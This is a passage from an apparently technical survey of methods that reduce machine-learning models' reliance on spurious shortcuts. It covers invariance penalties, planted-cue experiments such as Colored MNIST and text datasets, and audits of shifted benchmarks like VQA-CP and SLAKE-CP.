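With $g=1$, the main model does not rely on the smile at all. This is the best outcome of any method in this section, but it requires the designer to know that the smile is the shortcut. The combined prediction is the same in all three rows, so the ordinary loss is too, and the entropy penalty keeps favouring a larger $g$. With $g=2$, the main model always predicts the opposite of what the smile indicates. It relies on the shortcut as much as ERM does, but it gets the highest test score.

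Clark and colleagues observed a milder overcorrection in a text task with a planted cue when the weight was fixed at 1. On examples where the cue was random, the main model gave the class indicated by the cue a probability of 22.5%, whereas 33% would have meant no reliance on the cue. With a learned weight and no entropy penalty, the probability was 34.5%. The weight did not collapse to zero in this task, so the penalty appeared unnecessary. The penalty mattered more in a reading-comprehension task with distracting sentences, where it raised the average weight from 0.13 to 5.16. This large weight does not necessarily indicate overcorrection, because the shortcut model's predictions were weak.

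The penalty's strength therefore matters, and Clark and colleagues chose it using the test set, which they acknowledge as a caveat. In the example, choosing it by test accuracy would select the model that contradicts the smile. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) used a separate out-of-distribution development set to choose the strength in its own experiments with this penalty. That keeps the test set out of the choice, but if the shortcut is also reversed in the development set, choosing the strength this way will favour the same mistake.

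### Training a branch to capture the shortcut

Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, compress the features of a trained, biased model to obtain a shortcut representation, without assuming that the shortcut comes from one modality. They assume that a representation with limited capacity keeps the simplest predictive features, which tend to be shortcuts. Like Clark and colleagues, they want the shortcut representation to predict the label, whereas CaMIB's is meant to be uninformative. CaMIB also uses compression to clean its features rather than to find what to remove. In the example, the bottleneck calculation supports Patil and colleagues' use of compression, since moderate compression keeps the smile and loses the words.

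They propose two corrections. ATE-D, named after the average treatment effect, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the biased features and then reconstructs them. Clustering the compressed features gives a small dictionary of supposed confounders $g_1,\dots,g_J$. ATE-D then multiplies each biased feature vector $r_i$ by

$$w_i=1-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cos\big(F(r_i),g_j\big),$$

where $F$ is the compressing half of the autoencoder. A vector with an average similarity of 0.6 to the dictionary keeps 40% of its size.

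Patil and colleagues present this as a form of backdoor adjustment. An average treatment effect is the difference between two backdoor-adjusted predictions, one with the treatment and one without. ATE-D calculates neither prediction. Instead, it approximates the adjustment by moving the average inside the network and replacing it with a similarity score. If one vector contains both the words and the smile, the weight shrinks them equally. The autoencoder learns without labels, so it keeps whatever information helps reconstruction, whether or not that information predicts the answer.

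TE-D, named after the total effect, does use labels. It compresses the biased feature $z$ into a confounder feature $z_c$, and trains $z_c$ to predict the answer while minimising its rate, an estimate of the number of bits needed to encode it to a given precision. It then subtracts one from the other. The total effect of an input $m$ is

$$\mathrm{TE}=A_{m,C_m}-A_{m^*,C_m},$$

where $A$ is the answer, $m^*$ means no input, and $C_m$ is the confounder's value under $m$. Keeping $C_m$ in both terms should cancel its direct contribution. TE-D approximates this difference by $z-z_c$.

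In the example, subtraction works if $z_c$ contains exactly the smile's contribution: $(1.73\,s+1.10\,w)-1.73\,s=1.10\,w$. But if $z_c$ is a single number trained only to predict the label, its best value is $1.73\,s+1.10\,w$, and subtracting it leaves nothing. Minimising the rate should make $z_c$ simpler, but the network can also reduce the rate by shrinking $z_c$ and enlarging the weights applied to it. For a one-dimensional feature with unit variance and a squared precision of 0.01, shrinking it tenfold in this way cuts the rate from 3.3 bits to 0.5 without changing any prediction. Subtracting the shrunken feature would then remove little of the shortcut.

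TE-D also has a contrastive loss, meant to keep the corrected feature $z-z_c$ close to the original and far from the confounder. The printed formula is missing the minus sign this requires, so minimising it would have the opposite effect.

Some evidence suggests that TE-D's branch captures real shortcuts. It predicted only 0.34% of the possible answers, but those answers covered about 67% of the training questions. On shifted test data, its most frequent answers still matched the training data. These results show that the branch learned common answers, but not that it excluded genuine evidence.

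Compression also cannot resolve the ambiguity in pooled data. A method that removes the smile because it is the easiest predictive feature to keep would also remove it in Lin and colleagues' second world, where the smile is the lasting cue.

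## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Experimenters plant a shortcut by adding a cue to the data, or resampling the data, so that the cue agrees with the label at a chosen rate. Knowing this rate lets them measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the cue. Let $A_1$ be the model's accuracy on examples where the cue agrees with the label, and $A_0$ its accuracy on the rest. If the cue agrees on a fraction $p$ of examples, overall accuracy is $pA_1+(1-p)A_0$. In Colored MNIST, $p$ is 0.85 in the pooled training data and 0.1 in the test data, so training accuracy minus test accuracy equals $0.75(A_1-A_0)$. A model that ignores colour has $A_1=A_0$. With natural shortcuts, $p$ is usually unknown, and nobody can train a comparison model on the same data without the cue.

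This control also limits what the experiment can show, because the environments vary only one cue and the test reverses only that cue. Suppose a bright tone of voice agrees with the label on 80% of clips in both training environments. An invariance penalty would not penalize reliance on tone, and a test that reverses only the smile would not reveal it. The model would pass the test and then fail at any site where tone is misleading. Success with a planted cue is therefore evidence that the penalty reduces reliance on that cue, but only weak evidence that it does so for cues nobody has identified.

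### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues began with simulated regression data in which they knew the correct weight for every variable, so they could measure a model's reliance on each variable directly from its weights. In all eight versions of the simulation, IRM's weights on both the causal and the non-causal variables were closer to the correct values than ERM's, usually by orders of magnitude.

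They then tested IRM on Colored MNIST. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their scores.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Implied $A_1-A_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 94 points |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 5 points |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 1 point |

Memorised training images slightly inflate the ERM figure. IRM removed most, but not all, of the dependence on colour, and it was less accurate than the model trained without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that IRM's most confident scores still corresponded to different label probabilities in different environments. They suspected that too few examples received such scores to estimate the difference well.

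In the hardest setting of the variant by Guo and colleagues, where colour also reveals the environment, IRM reached 49.3% test accuracy, twice ERM's 24.6% but no better than guessing. As they gradually changed the training data from the original version to the harder one, IRM's accuracy fell gradually.

Guo and colleagues balanced the classes within each environment so that the environment no longer predicted the label, but this did not help. Their choice of colours may explain why. In the hardest setting, 90% of positive images are green in one training environment and 90% are blue in the other, while 90% of negative images are red in both. After balancing, about 95% of red images are negative in each training environment, so the rule "red means negative" passes the invariance test, but it fails in the test environment, where 80% of red images are positive.

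Gat and colleagues tested their functional-entropy penalty on a different version, in which each digit has its own typical colour in training and the test images are grey. They reported the highest accuracy reached during training and the final accuracy.

| Model | Highest accuracy on grey images | Final accuracy on grey images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.31% | 41.11% |
| Weight decay | 98.23% | 47.32% |
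| Functional Fisher information penalty | 98.38% | 96.17% |

The untreated network's peak accuracy was just below both the penalised network's peak and the 98.47% of a network trained on grey images. It learned the digits' shapes, then came to depend on colour as training continued. The penalty's advantage is therefore 55 points at the end of training, but 0.07 points when comparing the two networks' peak accuracies.

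Finding that moment requires grey or recoloured validation images, because colour still predicts the label in images from the training distribution. A developer who has suitable images could stop early instead of using a penalty. Without them, the penalty is useful because it makes the stopping time matter much less, although the developer still has to choose its strength somehow.

Early stopping does not explain all of Gat and colleagues' results. In their test with dogs and cats, the untreated network never exceeded 80.1% during training, while the penalised one reached 96.0%.

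### Three kinds of shortcut in text

In the most systematic recent test of IRM, Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRMv1 with ERM on three text datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance). Each dataset has between 87,000 and 128,000 texts. They created shortcuts in each dataset in three ways.

- **Label-generated:** the label determines an extra word, such as "moon" or "sun", which the researchers insert before common words like "the" throughout the text. The word matches the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test it never does.
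- **Confounding:** a hidden variable biases the training labels and also determines the inserted word. The word misreports the hidden variable in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other, and always in the test, which uses unbiased labels.
- **Selection:** nobody edits the texts. The researchers keep mostly those in which an existing property fits the label, such as helpful reviews with high star ratings or romances with long descriptions. These make up 70% and 90% of the two training environments. The test contains only texts that break the pattern.

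Both methods used the same frozen DistilBERT encoder, a small pretrained language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. Training adjusted only a linear layer on top, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Shortcut | Dataset | Same distribution: ERM | Same distribution: IRM | Reversed shortcut: ERM | Reversed shortcut: IRM |
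|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
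| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine settings, IRM did better when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and worse on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. A model that stops using a predictive cue should show both changes.

IRM's accuracy still fell between the two tests in eight of the nine settings, which suggests that some reliance on the shortcut remained. Other differences between the tests could explain part of the drop, especially for confounding, where the labels changed too.

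Because the encoder was frozen, ERM and IRM received identical representations of each text. IRM therefore could not remove the shortcut from these representations and could only learn to give it less weight.

The result for confounding is the least secure. In the published results of Grunenwald and colleagues' search for a good penalty weight, ERM beat IRM for confounding on every dataset, at every noise level and with every weight, yet they describe IRM as consistently better. The search averaged over different shortcut strengths, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above, but this may not explain the complete reversal.

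The search also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed data, which favours IRM because ERM has no comparable setting to tune. But weights from 50 to 125 usually gave similar results in most of the label-generated and selection settings, so this advantage is unlikely to account for gains of 50 points.

### How far the environments must differ, and how noisy the labels are

For label-generated and selection shortcuts, Grunenwald and colleagues next varied the gap between the two environments' rates of agreement between cue and label, keeping the average at 85%. With no gap, the cue is equally reliable in both environments, so IRM behaves like ERM. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the gap widened.

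The success with small gaps probably depended on large datasets. In the squared-loss example with words and a smile, the penalty on a predictor that uses only the smile is proportional to the square of the gap. Reducing the gap from 10 percentage points (rates of 90% and 80%) to 1 point (85.5% and 84.5%) would therefore raise the weight needed to favour the words over the smile from about 12 to about 1,200.

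Sampling noise matters at this scale. With 40,000 texts per environment, as in the Amazon data, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so a one-point gap is clearly detectable. With 500 clips per environment, the standard error is 2.3 points, and a one-point gap could not be distinguished from noise.

The researchers also flipped a growing share of the training labels at random. This weakens the genuine evidence but leaves the shortcut as strong as before. As the share rose from zero to a quarter on the IMDB data with inserted words, ERM's accuracy on the reversed test fell from 51.6% to 7.5%, while IRM's rose from 68.5% to 73.8%.

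On AG News, the IRM penalty helped only when some labels were flipped. With no flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% on the reversed test and IRM scored 73.3%. With a quarter of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%. ERM relies heavily on a shortcut when the genuine evidence is weaker than the shortcut. Many experiments with planted shortcuts, including Colored MNIST, add label noise to create this condition, so they tend to exaggerate how badly ERM does on tasks where the genuine evidence is strong.

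### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used more realistic cues. The first used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies, to predict which of two professions a person has. One profession in each pair is mostly male and the other mostly female. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender fitted the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the biographies otherwise made the profession too easy to identify.

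Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%), which again fits the idea that ERM relies on shortcuts when better evidence is weak. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, still below chance. The penalty weight was 1,000, ten times the weight in the main experiments.

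The second experiment measured reliance more directly by changing the cue within the same text. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. They then inserted into test reviews the name associated with the opposite label. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy the model lost.

| Model | Accuracy over all test conditions | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
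|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, weight 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, weight 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, weight 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The weight with the best overall accuracy left most of the reliance in place. At a weight of 100, the average loss was only 4.9 points, but this average is misleading because inserting Freeman still made the model worse on negative reviews, while inserting Sandler made it better on positive ones. Either name now pushed predictions towards positive. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoder had learned unequal associations with the two actors in pretraining, so a single penalty weight could not neutralise both. Natural cues will often have this complication, which the inserted words "moon" and "sun" were chosen to avoid.

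When a quarter of the training reviews contained an inserted name, a weight of 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average loss from 29.1 to 11.5 points. The best weight therefore depends on how common the shortcut is, which a developer would not normally know.

All of these experiments used only text, and the researchers built every pair of environments to expose the cue they were studying. The linear layer also made the problem easier. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM works for linear models when there are more environments than shortcuts, and these experiments had two environments and one planted cue. But a fully trained multimodal network has many possible shortcuts and is flexible enough to satisfy the penalty while still relying on them.

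### Planted cues in multimodal data

Few recent experiments plant a cue in one input modality of an image-text or audio-visual model and compare an invariance penalty with ERM. The closest ones test other remedies or use simplified data.

Wang and colleagues tested C3R on synthetic multimodal data in which some factors were both sufficient and necessary for the label, some only sufficient, some only necessary, and some spurious. They used a distance-based score to measure how strongly the learned representation correlated with each kind of factor. C3R's representations correlated more with the sufficient and necessary factors, and less with the spurious ones, than other methods' representations did.

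This is weak evidence about reliance. In the words-and-smile example, a representation that contains only the words still has a correlation of 0.35 with the smile, because both track the label. The correlation can also understate reliance, because a smile stored on a much smaller scale than the words barely affects the distances between clips, but later layers can still amplify and use it. Changing the spurious factor and counting how many predictions change would have been a better test, and synthetic data make it easy.

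Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, did run a test of this sort for models that predict sound from video. In their simulation, an event such as an impact determines the sound, while an object's appearance affects only the video. During training, appearance matches the event at a chosen rate. In the test, the two are unrelated. Their penalty changes the appearance $n$ to a random value $n'$, keeps the event fixed, and punishes any change in the predicted sound:

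$$L=\|f(x)-y\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{n'}\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the video, $x'$ is the edited video and $y$ is the true sound.

| Appearance matches event in training | Test error, ordinary model | Test error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
| 90% | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 95% | 0.0026 | 0.0021 |
| 100% | 0.1816 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary model failed badly only when the match was perfect. At a 95% match, the few exceptions were enough for it to learn the event. ERM fails in Colored MNIST despite many more exceptions because shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, whereas the event here predicts the sound almost perfectly. When the match was perfect, passing the video through a compressed shared representation did not help, and the error was still 0.1637.

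This penalty directly targets reliance on the cue, so it needs no environments, but the designer must know the cue and be able to edit it. Xu and colleagues prove that if several cues each match the event perfectly, editing only some of them can leave the model relying on the others. They call unknown cues the central open problem.

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that several medical modalities can share. A hospital might enrol older patients with a disease and younger people without it, so that brain scans and memory tests both carry information about age that misleadingly predicts the disease. The method compares at least three groups of patients to find what varies with enrolment, then subtracts the evidence that enrolment contributed. In two simulated settings where the enrolment pattern was reversed, this raised the AUROC for identifying the disease from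 0.043 to 0.883 and from 0.265 to 0.825. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random patient with the disease above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Subtracting the evidence from a random direction did not help. However, the model received the simulation's true underlying variables, so the experiment did not test the hardest step, which is recovering those variables from scans and test results.

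One of their examples also shows why ignoring a shortcut may not be enough. Disease and age group are each coded as +1 or −1, and a measurement equals their sum plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Age matches disease in 90% of patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second. A rule that uses only age therefore has an error of 10% at the first and 90% at the second. A rule that subtracts age from the measurement has an error of 2.3% at both. A rule that uses only the measurement has an error of about 5% at the first and 45% at the second, because age affects the measurement too. The model needs age to interpret the measurement, so a penalty that stopped it from using age would still leave a large error at the second hospital.

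### Conditions for success

Invariance penalties have worked best when researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments around it. In a 2021 study of natural language inference, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from IRM when the environments were existing genres of text. IRM did better when the environments differed in how common a known bias was.

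The pooled data must also still contain the bias. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) tested a variant of IRM in which each environment trains its own output layer and the model averages their predictions. Its two environments, one of original text and one of modified text, used gendered words differently. The variant reduced gender bias more than ordinary training did when the modified environment was less than 80% of the size of the original, but beyond that the two methods were indistinguishable. The modified text had probably by then almost cancelled the bias in the pooled data, so ordinary training had little bias left to learn.

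Stable class proportions also matter, particularly for sentiment, where the speaker's attitude produces the words. Suppose that at every site, positive and negative speakers each use words that match their attitude 75% of the time. If half the clips at one site are positive, a clip with positive words is positive 75% of the time. If 80% of the clips at another site are positive, the figure is 92%. An invariance penalty would penalize reliance on the words, even though they are genuine evidence of sentiment. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the classes balanced everywhere, but clips grouped naturally by speaker or channel often won't be balanced.

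Finally, choosing the penalty weight usually requires data in which the shortcut fails. Someone who can collect such data already knows the shortcut, and can often edit it, rebalance the data or stop training early instead. Invariance penalties would be most useful for shortcuts that nobody has identified, but planted experiments have not yet tested them in that case.

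## Benchmarks with shifted data, and audits of them

Benchmarks with shifted data use cues that arise naturally in a dataset. Their designers find a pattern, such as the link between a question's opening words and its answer, and rearrange the examples so that the pattern differs between training and test. An experimenter who plants a cue knows exactly what changed, but the planted cue may not behave like a natural one. Much of the published evidence for the penalties comes from three shifted benchmarks: VQA-CP, SLAKE-CP and an out-of-distribution (OOD) version of CMU-MOSI.

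### How designers build the shifted splits

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP ("changing priors") in 2018 by re-splitting VQA v2, a large visual question answering dataset, into new training and test sets. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, the procedure sorts questions into 65 types by their first few words, then groups all examples that share a question type and an answer. It randomly assigns each group to training or test, while ensuring that most words in the test questions also appear in training. If most of the "yes" group for "Is there a" goes to training and most of the "no" group to the test, a model that has learned to say "yes" will fail on the test. For question types with few plausible answers, answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training.

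SLAKE-CP applies the same idea to SLAKE, a medical dataset with 642 images and about 14,000 question–answer pairs.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* introduces an OOD version of CMU-MOSI. It uses simulated annealing to build a test set in which words correlate with sentiment very differently than they do in training. This search method makes many small random changes, keeps those that bring the test set closer to that goal, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The dataset has two versions, one for classifying sentiment into seven levels and one for separating positive from negative.

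Each of the three benchmarks rearranges a single dataset, so the test contains no new hospitals, cameras or annotators. Each also shifts only one chosen relation. In the words-and-smile example, a model that follows the smile would still have 85% accuracy on a test that changed only how often the words agree with the label. The OOD version of CMU-MOSI targets words, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on smiles, the shortcut Mai and Han use to motivate CmIR.

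### Three faults in the use of VQA-CP

By 2020, VQA-CP had become the standard test for methods meant to stop models from guessing answers from the question alone. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* audited how researchers were using it and identified three faults.

Most methods exploited knowledge of how the benchmark was made. Some directly used the question's opening words, which determined the split. Others gained because answer frequencies are inverted between training and test. A method can gain this way without its designers intending it, since anything that pushes a model away from common training answers will push it towards common test answers.

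Researchers also used the test set to choose their settings, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. This is a bigger problem when the data is shifted, because the settings that work best on the test set can be very different from those that work best on the training distribution. The audit notes that random guesses beat a trained model on some question types, so a network may score highest before training or soon after it starts. A researcher who uses test accuracy to decide when to stop training could therefore choose a network that has learned very little.

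Finally, researchers measured in-distribution accuracy after retraining the model on VQA v2, so the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores came from two different models. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so its "yes" and "no" answers are fairly balanced. A method that inverts common answers therefore has little to invert, and its VQA v2 score doesn't show how much accuracy it loses on VQA-CP's own training distribution. The audit measured this loss on 8,000 examples held out from VQA-CP's training data.

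To show how much these faults matter, the audit tested several deliberately simple methods. One guesses at random according to the training frequencies of the answers for each question type, and another uses the inverse of those frequencies. A third takes an ordinary trained model and discards its highest-scoring answer. The last, a random-image regulariser, pairs each training question with the wrong image and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The table shows accuracy in percent.

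| Method | Held-out training data | Shifted test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random guesses, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary model, top answer discarded | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random-image regulariser, weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
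| Random-image regulariser, weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

Inverted guessing, which uses the first few words of the question and not the image, beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Discarding an ordinary model's top-scoring answer nearly doubled its yes/no accuracy, though neither method has any practical use.

The in-distribution check, which retrains the model on VQA v2, understated the harm from the random-image regulariser. At a weight of 12, the regulariser lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on held-out examples from VQA-CP's training data, but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

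### Which questions the gains come from

Judging from the scores by question type, about 29% of the test questions have yes/no answers, 15% have number answers and 56% have other answers. At a weight of 12, the random-image regulariser gained 16.6 points in overall accuracy over the ordinary model. Given those shares, yes/no and number questions, which are the easiest to game, contributed 11.9 and 4.5 of these points, and other questions contributed only 0.1.

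The method of Clark and colleagues scored 48.8% on VQA-CP without its entropy penalty (Learned-Mixin) and 52.0% with it. By the same calculation, about 2.5 of the 3.2 points came from number questions, where accuracy rose from 14.6% to 31.1%, while yes/no accuracy hardly changed. After retraining on VQA v2, the method scored 63.3% without the penalty and 56.4% with it, and yes/no accuracy was 16 points lower with the penalty. In the words-and-smile example, making this penalty too strong produced a model that predicted the opposite of what the smile indicated, which raises accuracy when the shortcut reverses and lowers it otherwise. The benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

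The functional-entropy penalty of Gat and colleagues scored 54.55% on VQA-CP, against 52.05% for the method they compared it with. The random-image regulariser scored slightly higher, at 55.4%, but left accuracy on "other" questions almost unchanged. The functional-entropy penalty may have made the model use the image better, but an overall score on VQA-CP is not enough to establish this.

The audit cites a simple classifier that identifies the type of answer a question needs for more than 99% of questions. Someone could use it to apply inverted guessing to the yes/no and number questions and a model to the rest. If the model scored 48% on its share, the combination would reach about 58.5% overall. That is higher than every method in the audit's comparison, although nearly half of the answers would ignore the image.

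For these reasons, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends judging methods on "other" questions alone, where guessing rarely works. It also recommends testing the same trained model on held-out training data, repeating small comparisons with several random seeds, and checking that the effect of a penalty grows with its weight.

### Unshuffling, an invariance method for VQA

Damien Teney, who initiated the audit, had earlier developed unshuffling with Ehsan Abbasnejad and Anton van den Hengel. This method divides the training data into environments and trains for features that work in all of them, so it belongs to the same family as IRM. Its overall score on VQA-CP was 42.4%, almost ten points below Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty, but it scored slightly higher on "other" questions, at 47.2% against 47.0%.

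Unshuffling looked better still when Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on "other" questions. It raised accuracy on the shifted test from 43.3% to 48.1% and lowered accuracy on held-out training data by 0.8 points. In the same setting, the random-image regulariser's best result was a gain of 2.0 points on the shifted test and a loss of 2.3 on held-out training data, though it started from a stronger model. Teney and colleagues also chose unshuffling's settings on data held out from training, not on the test set, so its results are some of the better evidence that an invariance method can reduce reliance on a natural shortcut.

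Choosing the environments still depended on knowing the shortcut. Unshuffling can divide the data by various features, but it scored highest on VQA-CP when it used the true question prefix, which the benchmark's designers had used to create the shift. Similarly, in the experiments with planted cues, IRM worked best when researchers built the environments around the cue. Unshuffling might also reduce other biases with the right environments, but VQA-CP scores would not show this because the designers did not deliberately shift any other bias.

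### Gains credited to looking at the right part of the image

A score can also rise for a reason unrelated to the theory behind a method. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this for two methods, HINT and SCR. Both aim to improve visual grounding, which is how far a model bases its answer on the relevant part of the image. They use human annotations, such as maps of where people looked, and penalise the model when its answer is more sensitive to other regions than to the annotated ones. Both had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten points.

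Shrestha and colleagues ran a negative control by replacing the human annotations with useless ones. In one version, they inverted the annotations so that the model learned to attend to irrelevant regions. In others, they assigned importance at random, either once or again in each pass through the data. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Annotations | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
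|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The ordinary model scored 84.0% in training and 40.1% in the test. Every treated version therefore gained about eight or nine points in the test, whatever annotations it used, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The versions also succeeded and failed on much the same questions. A model with human annotations and one with useless annotations were both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions, compared with 81% to 86% for the ordinary model and any treated one.

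Human annotations improved grounding a little, but the image region that most influenced a correct answer was still outside the three most relevant regions in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by regularisation, which makes the model fit the training data less closely and so forget some of its answer patterns. They then designed a penalty that uses no annotations at all and simply pushes the score of every answer towards zero:

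$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,0),$$

where $P$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, $A$ contains the correct scores, BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda=1$. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on the test, and applying it to all of the data gave 48.2%.

When the penalty is applied to all the data, the loss for an answer whose correct score averages $p$ is lowest at a score of $p/2$. A model that minimised this loss exactly would halve every score and choose the same answers as before. The improvement must therefore come from how the network changes during training or from its limited ability to fit the data. This supports the conclusion that the annotations were unnecessary, but "forgetting" remains a hypothesis about why the penalty works.

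A similar control would be useful for learned instruments. If a random vector worked as well as the instrument, the causal explanation for the gain would lose most of its support.

### Later work on grounding

Later studies found a larger role for grounding. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, cite one study in which good grounding strongly predicted correct answers, and another in which accuracy depended more on grounding when the data were shifted. They argue that the relationship had been hard to establish because the usual shifted tests do not require grounding.

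To check this, they sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether the model had relied on the relevant objects. They used UpDn, an older attention-based model, and LXMERT, a pretrained transformer. The table covers two tests based on GQA, a dataset of questions about the objects in a scene. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Model | Accuracy under shift | Correct answers with poor grounding, under shift | The same, without shift |
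|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | UpDn | 44.6% | 67% | 71% |
| GQA-CP-large | LXMERT | 53.5% | 68% | 71% |
| GQA-OOD | UpDn | 43.7% | 64% | 67% |
| GQA-OOD | LXMERT | 47.1% | 66% | 67% |

About two-thirds of the correct answers on the shifted tests were poorly grounded, only slightly fewer than without the shift. The share would be small if these tests exposed models that ignore the relevant part of the image. Some of these answers may be legitimate, because an object's surroundings can be informative too. But accuracy on these tests is clearly a poor guide to whether a model relied on the right object.

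Reich and Schultz therefore created GQA-AUG, a test that keeps each question but edits the model's description of the image. If the answer is "cat", the cat becomes a dog, a bird or another animal. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% with the original descriptions to 16.3% with the edited ones, and LXMERT's fell from 42.0% to 13.8%.

The models were then retrained with image descriptions that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects. This method leaves the questions and answers unchanged, so it cannot benefit from inverted answer frequencies. Accuracy on the questions with edited image descriptions rose to 64.4% for UpDn and 58.7% for LXMERT, while accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same. Grounding can therefore bring large gains on a test that requires it, which VQA-CP does not. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the edited descriptions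 also contain accurate information about the relevant object, so the new training data resembled the test more closely than ordinary training data did. The edits were also made to lists of object names and properties rather than to photographs.

### DCI on SLAKE-CP

DCI, which combines backdoor adjustment with a learned instrument, scored highest of the methods Xu and colleagues compared on SLAKE-CP. They report 52.9% for DCI and 49.2% for the next method, DeCoCT, each with a spread of ±0.6 points. The difference is much larger than the spreads, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

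It is less clear that DCI is more robust. On the ordinary version of SLAKE, DCI scored 88.6% and DeCoCT 84.9%, the same 3.7-point lead as on SLAKE-CP, so both methods scored 35.7 points lower on SLAKE-CP. On open questions, which have no answer options to choose from, DCI's lead was 4.3 points on SLAKE and 2.9 on SLAKE-CP. These figures are what one would expect from a model that is generally stronger but loses just as much accuracy under the shift.

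A baseline with the same encoders could separate the two explanations. DCI starts from PMC-CLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and text. On ordinary SLAKE, DCI scored 83.0% without its two causal modules and higher with them, so the modules or their added parameters help there. Xu and colleagues do not report this baseline on SLAKE-CP, where it would be most informative.

Some scores in Xu and colleagues' comparison may not be comparable with the rest. Each overall score is an average of the scores on open and closed questions, weighted by how common each kind is, so the share of closed questions can be calculated from the three scores. The calculated share is about 52% for DCI, DeCoCT and three other methods, but between 93% and 97% for the remaining four. Those four results probably come from a different set of questions or a different way of averaging. One of the four is MEVF+BAN,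 whose fall to 29.1% Xu and colleagues cite as an example of severe degradation. With the mix of questions calculated for DCI, MEVF+BAN's overall score would be about 22%, which would widen DCI's lead over it.

SLAKE-CP may share VQA-CP's main weakness, since its designers also split the data by question type and answer. DCI scored 74.1% on closed questions and 30.2% on open ones. Scoring inverted random guesses would be easy and would show how much of the closed-question score a model could get without looking at the scan.

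### CaMIB and CmIR on the OOD version of CMU-MOSI

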